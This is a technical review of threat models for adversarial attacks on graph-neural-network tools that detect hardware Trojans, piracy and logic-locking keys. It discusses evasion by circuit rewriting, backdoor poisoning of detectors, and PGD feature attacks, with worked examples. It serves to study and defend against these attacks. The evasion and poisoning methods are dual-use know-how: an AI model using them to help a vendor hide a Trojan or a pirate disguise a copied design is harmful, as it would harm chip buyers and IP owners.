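# Threat models for adversarial attacks on machine learning in hardware security

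## Circuits, the learned tools that analyse them, and who might want to fool them

Hardware security is the branch of computer security that deals with chips themselves, including whether a chip contains logic that its designer didn't put there, whether a competitor has copied it, and whether its secret keys can leak. Since about 2020, researchers have used machine learning for much of this work, training models on circuits with known answers and then running them on unexamined circuits. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a model give a wrong answer, for example by redrawing a stolen circuit until a piracy detector no longer matches it with the original.

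Every published attack of this kind assumes a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, what resources it has, and when it acts. Two attacks with the same success rate can differ greatly in importance if one of them assumes powers that nobody in the chip industry has. To judge whether a threat model is realistic, readers need to know something about who handles a circuit on its way to becoming a chip and what the machine learning models compute.

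### From code to chip

A design house starts from a specification and describes the circuit in code, using a language such as Verilog, at what engineers call the register-transfer level (RTL). Synthesis software then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Other software places the gates and routes the wires to produce a physical layout. Once the layout passes its checks, the design house sends it to a foundry, the factory that makes the chips. Alrahis, Knechtel and Sinanoglu (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks*, note that this sequence has stayed largely the same even as machine learning has come into use in the individual steps.

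Few companies carry out all of it alone. Design houses buy ready-made blocks, such as encryption cores, from outside vendors. These blocks are called IP, short for intellectual property, and may be delivered as RTL (soft IP), a netlist (firm IP) or a finished layout (hard IP). Design houses also license their synthesis and layout software from tool vendors, and many, including NVIDIA and Apple, own no factory and send their designs to outside foundries. *AttackGNN* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2022 US Defense Department figure that 88% of microelectronics manufacturing takes place outside the United States.

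Each party therefore holds a different part of the design, and this limits the harm it can do.

| Party | What it holds | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside IP vendor | The block it sells, as RTL, netlist or layout | Hide malicious logic in the block before the sale |
| Design house | The whole design at every stage | Through a rogue employee, alter or leak the design |
| Tool vendor | Software that reads and rewrites the design | Have the software insert malicious logic during synthesis |
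| Foundry | The full layout, from which it can recover the netlist | Copy the design, make extra chips, or alter the layout |
| User | Finished, working chips | Take a chip apart and copy it |

*Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (Yasaei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers only three of these cases, all before manufacture: the rogue employee, the compromised tool and the dishonest vendor. A malicious foundry alters the layout, which is produced after the RTL, so checking the RTL cannot reveal the change. A dishonest vendor is hard to catch with most older methods because they need a trusted copy of the block for comparison, and the buyer has none.

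### Trojans, piracy, reverse engineering and locking

A hardware Trojan is malicious logic hidden in a circuit. It usually consists of a trigger, which is a condition that almost never occurs in normal operation, and a payload that leaks a key, corrupts a result or disables the chip when the trigger fires. *TROJAN-GUARD* (Thorat, Hasan et al., 2025) gives an example in a RISC-V processor. A 16-bit counter goes up whenever the processor handles certain kinds of instruction, including branches and jumps. When the count passes 100, the Trojan replaces the incoming instruction with one that stops the program. Because programs branch and jump constantly, this trigger would fire soon after start-up, and an ordinary test would probably expose it. A careful attacker would choose a condition that tests do not reach.

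Few Trojans have been confirmed outside the laboratory. Yasaei and colleagues cite a remote kill switch in Syrian radar in 2007, which remains press speculation, and an undocumented backdoor in Actel/Microsemi ProASIC3 chips, revealed in 2012. Detectors therefore learn from Trojans that researchers wrote, many of them from the public TrustHub collection.

IP piracy is the unauthorised copying or reuse of a design. According to *GNN4IP* (Yasaei, Yu and colleagues, 2021), the pirate can be a hardware designer, a competing company or the foundry. The pirate may have bought the design for limited use, received it from a disloyal employee, or recovered it from a layout or a chip, and then sells it as their own, perhaps after changing it to hide its origin. Gohil and colleagues put the loss from piracy at one memory maker, Micron, at an estimated $8.75 billion.

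Reverse engineering recovers a design from the finished product. An analyst opens the package, strips the chip layer by layer, photographs the layers with an electron microscope and identifies the gates. The result is a flat netlist of thousands or millions of gates, which doesn't show which gates form an adder or a controller. Grouping them into working parts is a second step, called functional reverse engineering. *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) traces the legitimacy of reverse engineering to a 1984 US statute. Companies use reverse engineering to find Trojans and stolen designs, though thieves also use it to steal designs.

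Logic locking defends against theft by adding gates that depend on a secret key, so that the circuit works only with the right key. In the simplest scheme, the designer places an XOR gate on a wire and connects one bit of the key as its second input. If the bit is 0, the signal passes unchanged, and if it is 1, the signal flips. An XNOR gate does the opposite. The foundry receives the locked design without the key, and the owner loads the key into protected memory after manufacture. Without further changes, an attacker could read the key from the gate types, since every XOR would mean a 0 and every XNOR a 1. Designers therefore run synthesis again to obscure this correspondence.

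### How a circuit becomes a prediction

Most of the relevant tools are graph neural networks (GNNs), models that classify nodes or whole graphs by passing information between connected nodes. A netlist converts easily to a graph, with each gate as a node and each wire as an edge. A parser reads the netlist and writes two matrices. The adjacency matrix records which gates share a wire. The feature matrix has one row per gate, which holds the node features, the numbers given to the model to describe that gate.

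*TrojanSAINT* (Lashen, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) describes each gate by its type, its number of incoming and outgoing connections, and its shortest distances to a circuit input and a circuit output. A full adder, which adds three bits *a*, *b* and *c* and returns a sum bit and a carry bit, needs five gates. If a gate that touches an input or output directly has distance 1, the five gates have the following features.

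| Gate | Computes | Type | Connections in | Connections out | Distance to input | Distance to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | a XOR b | XOR | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| g2 | g1 XOR c (the sum) | XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g3 | a AND b | AND | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| g4 | g1 AND c | AND | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| g5 | g3 OR g4 (the carry) | OR | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Gates g3 and g4 have identical rows although they do different jobs. Only their surroundings tell them apart, and a GNN brings the surroundings in by message passing. In each round, every node averages the vectors of its neighbours and combines the average with its own vector. In GraphSAGE, a common design that Lashen and colleagues also use, the update for node *u* in round *l* is

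$$h_u^{(l)} = \sigma\left(\left[\,W_l \cdot \frac{1}{|N(u)|}\sum_{v \in N(u)} h_v^{(l-1)},\;\; B_l\, h_u^{(l-1)}\right]\right)$$

$h_u^{(0)}$ is the row for node $u$ in the feature matrix, and $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours. $W_l$ and $B_l$ are weight matrices learned in training. The square brackets join two vectors end to end, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

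In the adder, g3 has one neighbouring gate, g5, so its neighbourhood average is the row of g5. The neighbours of g4 are g1 and g5, and their average is half XOR and half OR, with 1.5 outgoing connections. One round therefore separates g3 and g4, which started out the same. After a second round, the vector of g4 draws on all five gates.

A gate's surroundings help a classifier identify which working part of a circuit the gate belongs to. Alrahis and colleagues report in their 2022 survey that a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that considers each gate's features in isolation, reached 81.43% accuracy on this task. A GNN given the same features, which also takes the surrounding gates into account, reached 98.87%.

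After the last round, a small classifier can label each node separately. If the task is to classify the whole circuit, a readout step first merges the node vectors into one by taking their sum, average or maximum. Some tools instead start from a data flow graph, which software can extract from RTL or from a netlist. Its nodes are signals, constants and operations, and its edges show which value depends on which. With either kind of graph, a program computes the model's numerical inputs from the circuit, a step known as feature extraction. Someone who only supplies the circuit can change those inputs only by changing the design.

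### Five tools and their published accuracy

Five GNN-based tools come up again and again in work on attacks, and their accuracies all date from 2021 to 2023.

GNN4TJ detects Trojans in RTL. A design house that has bought a block enters the code, and the tool classifies the whole design as infected or clean. In *GNN4TJ*, the tool caught 97% of the designs infected with unknown Trojans (its recall) and took 21.1 milliseconds per design. When Yasaei and colleagues extended the method to netlists in 2022, recall on those was 84% and the time rose to 13.42 seconds.

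TrojanSAINT labels each gate in a netlist as Trojan or clean, which also shows its user where the Trojan sits. That user may be a design house or a laboratory that has recovered the netlist from a chip. Trojan gates are rare, averaging under 2% of the gates in the study's TrustHub circuits. In the more realistic of two tests by Lashen and colleagues, the model had never trained on the circuit it was labelling. Over 17 circuits, it caught on average 78% of the Trojan gates and correctly labelled 85% of the clean ones, though it caught only 13% of the Trojan gates on one circuit and all of them on several others. The better-known figures of 98% and 96% come from a best-case test that used the same circuits for tuning and scoring. Gohil and colleagues list these figures as the tool's claimed efficacy. An attack on TrojanSAINT therefore faces a weaker defence than their list suggests, because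 the tool already misses about a fifth of the Trojan gates on unfamiliar circuits.

GNN4IP is for an IP owner who suspects that a design has been copied. It takes two designs, both as RTL or both as netlists, converts each into a vector, and computes the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A score above a fixed threshold counts as piracy. Yasaei and colleagues report 97.21% accuracy on RTL and 94.61% on netlists. They built about 85,000 pairs from only 50 circuit designs and set aside a fifth of the pairs for testing. Because they split the data by pair rather than by design, a test pair could easily contain circuits that were also in the training data, so accuracy may be lower on new designs.

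GNN-RE does functional reverse engineering. It takes a flat netlist and predicts which part each gate belongs to, such as an adder, a multiplier or control logic. *GNN-RE* (Alrahis, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) reports an average accuracy of 98.82% and finds that traditional logic locking does not meaningfully change it. The tool's user may be an investigator looking for stolen IP or a thief studying a competitor's chip.

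Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2022) published OMLA as an attack on logic locking. It recovers the secret key from a locked netlist without a working chip. OMLA cuts out the small piece of circuit around each key gate and marks every gate in that piece with its distance from the key gate. A GNN then classifies the piece as belonging to a key bit of 0 or 1. This works because the repeated synthesis that is meant to hide the key leaves regular traces of its own. Gohil and colleagues report its accuracy as 89.55%. Either a dishonest foundry or a designer testing a lock before relying on it could run OMLA.

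The range of tools has since widened. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) reviews detectors built on language models. One of them, TrojanLoC, works on the Verilog text instead of a graph, so it can use the variable names and control flow that a graph discards. Its F1 score, which combines missed Trojans and false alarms, is 99% when it classifies modules. Its advantage depends on readable source code, and a netlist recovered from a chip has no meaningful names. Language models also predict which wires leak secrets through power consumption and help find security bugs in RTL.

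Graph-based tools remain in use alongside these. *RELIC-GNN* (2025) applies a GNN to netlists of millions of gates to find the registers that hold a circuit's control state. *Wrong Code, Right Structure* (2026) still uses GNN-RE as its main model and describes each gate with GNN-RE's features. Thorat and colleagues report 92.30% recall for Trojan detection on RTL. Nine of their eleven test designs were infected, so each missed Trojan lowers recall by about eleven percentage points. A single run cannot produce 92.30%, so the figure is presumably an average over several runs.

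### Evasion and backdoors

In an evasion attack, the model is already trained and fixed, and the attacker changes the input so that the model misclassifies it. In the full adder, replacing the AND gate g3 with a NAND gate followed by an inverter leaves the sum and the carry unchanged, but it adds a sixth row to the feature table and gives the OR gate g5 a different neighbour to average over. Enough such changes may switch the model's label from "pirated" to "not pirated" without changing what the circuit computes. The underlying weakness, which Alrahis and colleagues had identified in their 2022 survey, is that a GNN fails to recognise circuits with the same function but different structures unless its input also encodes what the gates compute.

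Attackers were adapting to Trojan detectors before the detectors used machine learning. According to Yasaei and colleagues, one early method flagged logic that stayed unused during testing, so other researchers designed Trojans from logic that was almost unused. A later method, FANCI, caught those, but another class with better-hidden triggers then defeated FANCI.

A backdoor attack happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training so that the model behaves normally on most circuits but gives a chosen answer whenever a secret pattern is present. *PoisonedGNN* (2023) applies this attack to hardware security, using GNN4TJ as a case study because its code is public. The literature calls the secret pattern a trigger, the same word it uses for the condition in a running chip that sets off a Trojan's payload. The backdoor's trigger is instead a feature of the design that causes the wrong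 prediction.

The motive for fooling a tool depends on who runs it. A vendor that has hidden a Trojan wants GNN4TJ or TrojanSAINT to report the design as clean, and a pirate wants a low similarity score from GNN4IP. A thief can run GNN-RE or OMLA, and then an honest designer has reason to mislead the tool. Evasion suits all of these parties because each already controls the circuit that goes into the tool. A backdoor also requires some control over training, which selling a block or copying a chip does not provide.

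## What a threat model has to state

A vendor that wants to sell an infected block to a customer who runs GNN4TJ needs more than the label "clean". The Trojan must still work, the block must still do the job that the customer bought it for, and it can't be so large or slow that the customer sends it back. The vendor may also have to manage all this without ever seeing the customer's copy of the tool. A full threat model covers such conditions in seven parts:

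- The goal is the output that the attacker wants from the tool. It isn't always the largest possible error. A designer defending a locked circuit against OMLA wants it to get half the key bits wrong, because a tool that got every bit wrong would give the key to anyone who flipped its answers.
- The allowed changes are the things the attacker can alter, such as the numbers the model reads, the gates, the RTL, the training circuits or the model itself.
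- The conditions that must still hold after the change usually include the circuit's function, the working of the Trojan, and the design rules, which a circuit must meet to be built (for example, one driver per wire).
- The cost limit covers the area, delay and power that the change adds to the chip, and also the attacker's own computing time and number of queries.
- Knowledge means what the attacker knows about the model, its input features and its training circuits.
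- Timing has two sides. The attacker acts before or after training, and at some stage of the design flow.
- The defender's reply is whatever the defender may do once the attacker has committed to a circuit, such as running synthesis again before the check, or retraining the model.

Most of this fits into one condition. Write $c$ for the original circuit, $c'$ for the altered one, $\varphi$ for feature extraction and $y^*$ for the output the attacker wants. Each possible reply $r$ turns the delivered circuit into $r(c')$ and may replace the model with a new one, $f_r$. The attack succeeds if the attacker finds a circuit $c'$ such that

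$$c' \in T(c), \quad I(c') = 1, \quad \text{cost}(c') \le B, \quad f_r(\varphi(r(c'))) = y^* \ \text{ for every } r \in R$$

$T(c)$ is the set of circuits that the allowed changes can produce from $c$, $I$ checks the conditions that must still hold, $B$ is the cost limit and $R$ is the set of the defender's replies. The attacker's knowledge does not appear in the condition because it affects only how the attacker can search for $c'$. Timing determines whether the attacker has any influence on the model. Omitting $R$ amounts to assuming that the defender does not respond.

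### AttackGNN's four headings

AttackGNN rewrites circuits until a GNN misclassifies them. Gohil and colleagues describe its attacker under four headings. Under "capacity", the attacker acts after training and cannot alter the model or plant a backdoor in it. Under "abilities", the attacker may change the circuit in any way that keeps its function and obeys the design rules. Under "knowledge", the attacker has black-box access and can submit circuits and read scores or labels, but cannot see the model's parameters or training labels. The "goal" is misclassification, such as making GNN4IP label a pirated circuit "not pirated".

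This statement omits two of the seven parts. It sets no resource limit, so a pirated copy twice the size of the original would count as a success, as would an attack that needed a million queries. It also doesn't allow the defender to respond. Finally, it doesn't specify which party in the supply chain is the attacker, although the five target tools have quite different adversaries, and a vendor would not have the same access to a tool as an honest designer.

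Gohil and colleagues state one further restriction only in the next section of their paper, not under the four headings. They reject methods that edit node features because their threat model doesn't let the attacker control those features directly. This restriction follows if the attacker can submit only a circuit.

In their conference talk, Gohil and colleagues called this the standard attack model and cited a 2018 study of physical attacks on image classifiers. That origin may explain the gaps, since an attacker who puts stickers on a stop sign doesn't have to consider chip area or clock speed.

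### NIST's taxonomy

The most widely shared vocabulary for these parts comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The three goals are to stop others from using the system (availability), to make it give wrong answers (integrity), and to extract information about the model or its training data (privacy). Evasion and backdoors are integrity attacks. A privacy attack on a chip tool might try to recover a design house's confidential circuits from a detector trained on them.

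The taxonomy lists six capabilities, and each has a plausible counterpart in chip analysis.

| Capability | Meaning | Possible case in chip analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change training samples | Contribute altered circuits to a public collection |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Supply a ready-trained detector with a backdoor |
| Testing data control | Change the inputs to a finished model | Rewrite a block before delivering it |
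| Label limit | A restriction: no control over training labels | Contribute circuits that someone else labels |
| Source code control | Change the learning software | Tamper with a library used in training |
| Query access | Submit inputs and read predictions | Run circuits through a purchased copy of the tool |

Ordinary evasion attacks require control of the testing data. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. An attacker who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor.

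The taxonomy distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. White-box attackers know everything about the system, black-box attackers know almost nothing but may be able to query it, and grey-box attackers fall in between. A grey-box attacker may know, for instance, which features the model uses. Vassilev and colleagues consider this knowledge important wherever feature extraction comes before the model, as it does in chip tools. An attacker who knows that TrojanSAINT reads gate types, connection counts and distances knows which gate properties are worth changing, even without the model's weights.

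The taxonomy gives much less detail about what has to stay true after the change. Vassilev and colleagues describe an adversarial example as similar to the original, for instance by some measure of distance, and they designed the taxonomy to apply to any kind of data. As a result, a researcher who edits a feature matrix and a vendor who rewires a netlist both count as having "testing data control", although the researcher does not have to produce a working circuit.

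### Feature space and problem space

Research on malware had already encountered this difference. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) separates the feature space, which contains a model's numerical inputs, from the problem space, which contains the real objects those inputs represent. These objects are programs in malware research and circuits in chip tools, so a problem-space attack on a chip tool is a design-space attack.

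In the feature space, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the numbers $x$ that makes the model prefer a target class $t$. If $h_i(x)$ is the model's score for class $i$, the attacker minimises

$$f_t(x + \delta) = \max_{i \ne t} h_i(x + \delta) - h_t(x + \delta)$$

and succeeds once the result is negative. For a Trojan detector with two classes, this is simply the score for "infected" minus the score for "clean". An attacker who knows the model can follow its gradient to a good $\delta$. Turning the new numbers back into a working object is the hard part, because feature extraction has no inverse in general and the gradient doesn't pass through it.

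Real changes also alter more numbers than the attacker intended. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as $\eta$, so an attacker who aims for $x + \delta$ ends up at $x + \delta + \eta$. In the full adder, an attacker who replaces g3 with a NAND and an inverter may want only the new gate type, but the swap also adds a row for the inverter and raises g3's distance to an output from 2 to 3. These side effects may help or spoil the attack.

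According to Pierazzi and colleagues, a realistic attack has to specify four kinds of constraint. All four also apply to circuits, though not equally strongly.

The available transformations are the edits the attacker can make. Preserved semantics means that the object still does what it should after those edits. Malware papers check this with a set of tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. Equivalence is decidable for digital circuits because they have a finite number of states, and design houses routinely use equivalence checkers. The check can be slow on a large design, but relying on a handful of tests is harder to justify in a hardware paper than in a malware paper.

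Plausibility means the object looks normal to a human inspector. Plausibility probably matters more for RTL, which engineers write and read, than for a netlist, which is generated by software and looks odd anyway.

The remaining constraint is robustness to preprocessing, meaning that the attack survives any clean-up the defender runs before the model. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on Android malware detectors for adding features that such a step could remove, for example by detecting unused permissions. In hardware the obvious clean-up is synthesis, which could merge the adder's NAND and inverter back into an AND. The formal definition from Pierazzi and colleagues requires preprocessing to leave the object unchanged, but few netlists would meet it because synthesis rearranges most of its input. A more useful requirement for circuits is that the model still gives the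 wrong answer after synthesis, as in the condition on $r(c')$ above.

An attacker can satisfy all four constraints at once, at least in software. Pierazzi and colleagues, using a set of 170,000 Android apps, moved code from harmless apps into malicious ones and evaded both a leading detector and a hardened version of it. Each new app took a few minutes on average to make. Their attacker had complete knowledge of the detector.

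### Four sets of reachable inputs

Papers on chip tools differ in how far they keep to real circuits, and it helps to write down which inputs each kind of attacker can reach. Feature extraction turns the circuit into $\varphi(c) = (A, X)$, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $X$ the feature matrix, and the model computes $f(A, X)$. An attacker who edits the features directly can reach

$$S_{\text{feat}} = \{(A, X') : \|X' - X\| \le \varepsilon\}$$

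An attacker who edits the graph can add or delete up to $k$ edges:

$$S_{\text{edge}} = \{(A', X) : A' \text{ differs from } A \text{ in at most } k \text{ edges}\}$$

An attacker who rewrites the circuit but keeps its function can reach

$$S_{\text{equiv}} = \{\varphi(c') : c' \equiv c,\ c' \text{ obeys the design rules},\ \text{cost}(c') \le B\}$$

where $c' \equiv c$ means that both circuits give the same outputs for the same inputs. A vendor or pirate with a free hand can reach

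$$S_{\text{harm}} = \{\varphi(c') : c' \text{ does the attacker's harm and passes the buyer's tests}\}$$

The full adder shows that the sets don't nest, so a tool that resists the largest set won't necessarily resist the others.

Feature edits and edge edits share only the original input, since feature edits hold $A$ fixed and edge edits hold $X$ fixed. $S_{\text{feat}}$ and $S_{\text{equiv}}$ partly overlap. The adder's carry comes from two AND gates, g3 and g4, which feed the OR gate g5. Replacing all three with NAND gates changes the gate types but not the carry or the wiring. If the feature matrix has one column per gate type, with a 1 for the gate's own type and 0 elsewhere, each replacement changes two entries by 1. The six changed entries give a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.45. Changing only g5, from OR to XOR, also preserves the carry, because g3 and g4 are never both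 1, and moves the input by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

| Change to the adder | Distance from $X$ | Same function? | Size of the changed gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| g3, g4 and g5 become NAND | 2.45 | Yes | Smaller |
| g5 becomes XOR | 1.41 | Yes | Usually larger |
| g3 alone becomes NAND | 1.41 | No | Smaller |
| g3 becomes NAND plus an inverter | Undefined, as $X$ gains a row | Yes | About the same |

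With $\varepsilon = 2$, the attacker may make the XOR change but not the three-NAND change, even though the NAND version takes less area. (In standard CMOS, a two-input NAND needs four transistors and an AND or OR needs six.) The same limit allows the third change, which breaks the adder, and inputs that no circuit can produce, such as a gate that is nine-tenths AND and one-tenth XOR. Distance in the feature matrix therefore doesn't measure how much area a change takes or whether the resulting circuit works.

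Edge edits run into problems sooner. Gohil and colleagues also use a full adder to show that an added edge can change the circuit's function and leave a gate input with two drivers, which violates the design rules. Because $S_{\text{edge}}$ holds $X$ fixed, the feature table still contains the old connection counts after the edit, so the features contradict the graph in a way that a parser's output normally would not.

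The two sets of real circuits, $S_{\text{equiv}}$ and $S_{\text{harm}}$, don't nest either. If a vendor chooses a different trigger or payload, the circuit's function changes and it is no longer in $S_{\text{equiv}}$, but it can still belong to $S_{\text{harm}}$ if the buyer's tests never set off the Trojan. Some Trojans leak a key through the chip's power consumption without changing its outputs, so an equivalent rewrite could delete the leaking gates and remove the harm. A rewrite may also stay within an area budget but be too slow for the buyer.

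Feature extraction also discards information, so an attacker can't check a circuit by looking at the model's input. If g3 takes $a$ and $c$ instead of $a$ and $b$, neither matrix changes, because the graph has nodes only for gates. The model's input is therefore the same for a correct adder and a broken one. Researchers have to test function and harm on the altered circuit itself.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about what feature-space results imply for real objects. By the first, a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does, provided that the limits on $\delta$ follow from what real objects can do. An arbitrary $\varepsilon$ does not meet this condition, so a Trojan detector that withstood every change within $\varepsilon = 2$ might still fail on a rewrite that lies outside it, like the three-NAND adder. By the second theorem, a successful feature-space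 attack guarantees a real one if the attacker can produce every permitted $\delta$ exactly, with a valid transformation. Images come close to meeting this requirement because an attacker can set each pixel separately. Netlists are further from it because changing one gate often changes the rows of others.

### Which party has which powers

The formulas don't specify who could make the changes. Hardware Trojan researchers have described the possible attackers for years, mostly without learned detectors in mind. *Hardware Trojan* (Tehranipoor, 2021) reproduces seven models from a survey by Xiao and colleagues, which differ in whether the IP vendor, the chip developer and the foundry are each trusted. They cover every combination with at least one untrusted party. In Model A, which Xiao and colleagues describe as very common, only the vendor is untrusted. In Model B, only the foundry is untrusted,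 and in Model C, only the developer, whose employees or design software may be malicious. *Ten years of hardware Trojans* (Xue, Gu and colleagues, 2020) uses a finer division that also includes attacks during testing and distribution.

*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's agency for innovation in cybersecurity, goes further and scores each role. Effort is $E = \kappa / \tau$, where $\kappa$ reflects how much reverse engineering the attacker needs and runs from 1 for RTL to 5 for a finished device. The value of $\tau$ is 1 if the attacker works in a trusted environment and 2 if not. Impact is $I = \tau \cdot \delta$, where $\delta$ (unrelated to the feature change above) is 2 for direct access to the design and 1 otherwise. The scores are judgements and are useful for little beyond ranking the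 roles.

The table gives their scores for typical cases. Its last column lists each role's likely power over a learned tool, inferred from the role itself.

| Role | Threat level | Effort | Impact | Can change | Likely power over a learned tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside vendor of RTL | Low | 1 | 1 | Its own block | Full control of the block that the tool checks, but none over training |
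| Rogue employee of the design owner, at RTL | Elevated | 1 | 2 | The owner's design | Can alter circuits before the check, and may be able to run the tool or tamper with its training |
| Maker of synthesis software | Elevated | 2 | 2 | Every netlist the software writes | Can evade checks on RTL, but must automate its changes |
| External design house, given RTL | High | 0.5 | 4 | RTL, netlist and layout | Can alter anything after the owner's last check, unless the owner checks the result too |
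| Foundry, at layout | High | 1.5 | 4 | Layout | Its changes escape any check made before manufacture |
| Assembly plant | High | 2 | 2 | Package and added parts | None over the netlist |
| End user | Not scored | – | – | Normally nothing | Can recover a netlist and run a tool such as GNN-RE on it |

Sisejkovic and colleagues give the vendor a low rating because it has no access to the customer's design. That rating seems at odds with Model A and with the many detectors built to check purchased blocks. Evasion depends on control over the circuit that the tool reads, and the vendor wrote that circuit, can rewrite it at leisure and understands it without reverse engineering. For attacks on a tool like GNN4TJ, the vendor is arguably the strongest attacker in the table. Sisejkovic and colleagues place the foundry among the greatest threats, but it would need to evade a tool like TrojanSAINT only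 if a laboratory later recovered the netlist from a finished chip.

The table has no row for the pirate because it covers only models of Trojan insertion. A pirate who has the design can rewrite the whole copy and needs only a product that customers will accept. An honest designer who wants to mislead a thief's tool has the same control over the circuit but must keep the chip fast and small enough to sell.

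All the scores are based on the assumption that each party acts alone, which Sisejkovic and colleagues say is usual among researchers. They suspect that cooperation may be more likely for a targeted, high-impact Trojan. In their example, an employee of the design owner reveals what the chip is for, an external design house inserts a Trojan triggered by a radio signal, an assembly plant adds the antenna, and an airline manufacturer's employee installs the chip in a particular aircraft. A plot against a learned detector could be much simpler. If an employee of the buyer copied the trained model and sent it to the vendor, the vendor would change from a black-box attacker to a white-box one.

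## Attacks that change the tool's input numbers directly

In a feature-space attack, the attacker edits the model's input numbers without changing the circuit. The technique comes from image recognition, where editing the numbers also edits the picture. With a netlist, however, the edited numbers may not correspond to any circuit.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input a little at a time in whichever direction hurts the model most. It needs a loss function $L(x, y)$, which is large when the model's answer for the input $x$ is far from the correct label $y$. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_x L$, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In each round, the attacker computes the gradient and moves the input a fixed distance $\alpha$ along it. If the input is now further than a limit $\varepsilon$ from the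 original, the attacker pulls it back to the nearest point within the limit. For ordinary Euclidean distance, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, give a rule equivalent to

$$x_k = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(x_{k-1} + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L(x_{k-1}, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_{k-1}, y)\|}\right)$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the pull back towards the original, called the projection.

Suppose a simple Trojan detector scores each gate as 0.6 × fan-in − 0.8 × fan-out, where fan-in and fan-out are the numbers of incoming and outgoing connections, and labels the gate "Trojan" if the score is positive. A Trojan gate with fan-in 2 and fan-out 1 scores 0.4, so it is detected. The loss rises fastest in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). One step of length 0.5 in that direction changes the fan-in to 1.7 and the fan-out to 1.4, which lowers the score to −0.1 and changes the label to "clean". A second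 step would reach (1.4, 1.8), at a distance of 1.0 from the original point. If the distance is limited to 0.8, the projection moves that point back to (1.52, 1.64).

No gate has a fan-in of 1.7. Rounding both numbers gives the original gate, which the detector catches. The nearest whole-number descriptions that fool the detector have either a fan-out of 2 or a fan-in of 1. Both are a distance of 1 from the original, and both require rewiring the circuit.

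Attacking a real GNN takes many steps because the gradient changes as the input moves. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave evidence that PGD is close to the best an attacker can do with gradients alone. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and reached very similar losses almost every time. They define the attacker's power as the set of permitted changes, and for images they choose this set so that the altered picture still looks the same to a person. A distance limit lacks this justification for circuits because nobody looks at the feature matrix.

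### A robustness test for circuit models

*Black-Box Robustness Probing of Graph Neural Networks for VLSI Circuit Netlists* (Karn, Knechtel and Sinanoglu, 2026) applies PGD to GNNs that analyse circuits. The researchers present the work as a diagnostic tool rather than a practical attack. They imagine a company that wants to rent a circuit-analysis model from a cloud provider, can't see inside the models on offer, and wants to know which is least sensitive to small input changes.

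They took circuits from two public benchmark collections, inserted three kinds of Trojan based on TrustHub designs, and trained small two-layer GNNs for four tasks. Three are Trojan detection at different scales: single gates (node level), groups of connected gates (subgraph level) and whole circuits (graph level). The fourth is recognising a gate's type. The attack changed the features but not the wiring.

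| Task | Test set | Accuracy on test set | Limit $\varepsilon$ | PGD steps | Predictions flipped | Accuracy on attacked sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan, node level | 36,715 gates | 100% | 5 | 40 of length 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Trojan, subgraph level | 102 subgraphs | 99.02% | 4 | 30 of length 1 | 9.68% | 90.32% |
| Trojan, graph level | 14 circuits | 92.86% | 0.3 | 15 of length 0.05 | 28.57% | 64.28% |
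| Gate type | 12,177 gates | 92.31% | 5 | 40 of length 1 | 30.68% | 69.32% |

Except at the graph level, the attacked samples were much smaller than the test sets. Karn and colleagues describe drawing 100 gates or 20 subgraphs from each class, but some of the percentages suggest smaller samples. For example, 9.68% would fit 3 of 31 subgraphs, and 30.68% would fit 27 of 88 gates. At the graph level, 28.57% is 4 of 14 circuits, which is so few that the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 8% to 58%.

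The limits also differ too much between rows for the results to be compared. At the node level, the attacker can change the 26 numbers that describe a single gate by a distance of up to 5. At the graph level, the limit is 0.3 for the entire circuit. Karn and colleagues call subgraph detection "substantially more robust" than node-level detection, but their subgraph attack had a smaller limit, shared among several gates.

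A change of 5 is also not obviously small, although they describe the node-level changes that way. If the features keep their natural scale, turning an AND gate with two incoming connections and one outgoing connection into an XOR gate with five incoming and four outgoing would move the row by only 4.47. A detector that changes its answer after such an edit may be behaving correctly, since its input now describes a different gate.

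At the graph level, Karn and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 after the last PGD step. Unless they scaled it down afterwards, this noise alone would move the feature matrix of a 1,000-gate circuit by about 16, more than fifty times the limit. Some of the four flips may therefore be due to noise.

A flip rate from PGD is a minimum, because a better search might flip more predictions. With a limit of 12 on the size of the change and steps of length 2, Karn and colleagues flipped all the node-level Trojan predictions, but with the same limit and steps of length 6 they flipped only 83%. This was slightly less than the 84% they flipped with a limit of 5, even though every change within 5 is also within 12. The longer steps probably skipped over changes that would have worked.

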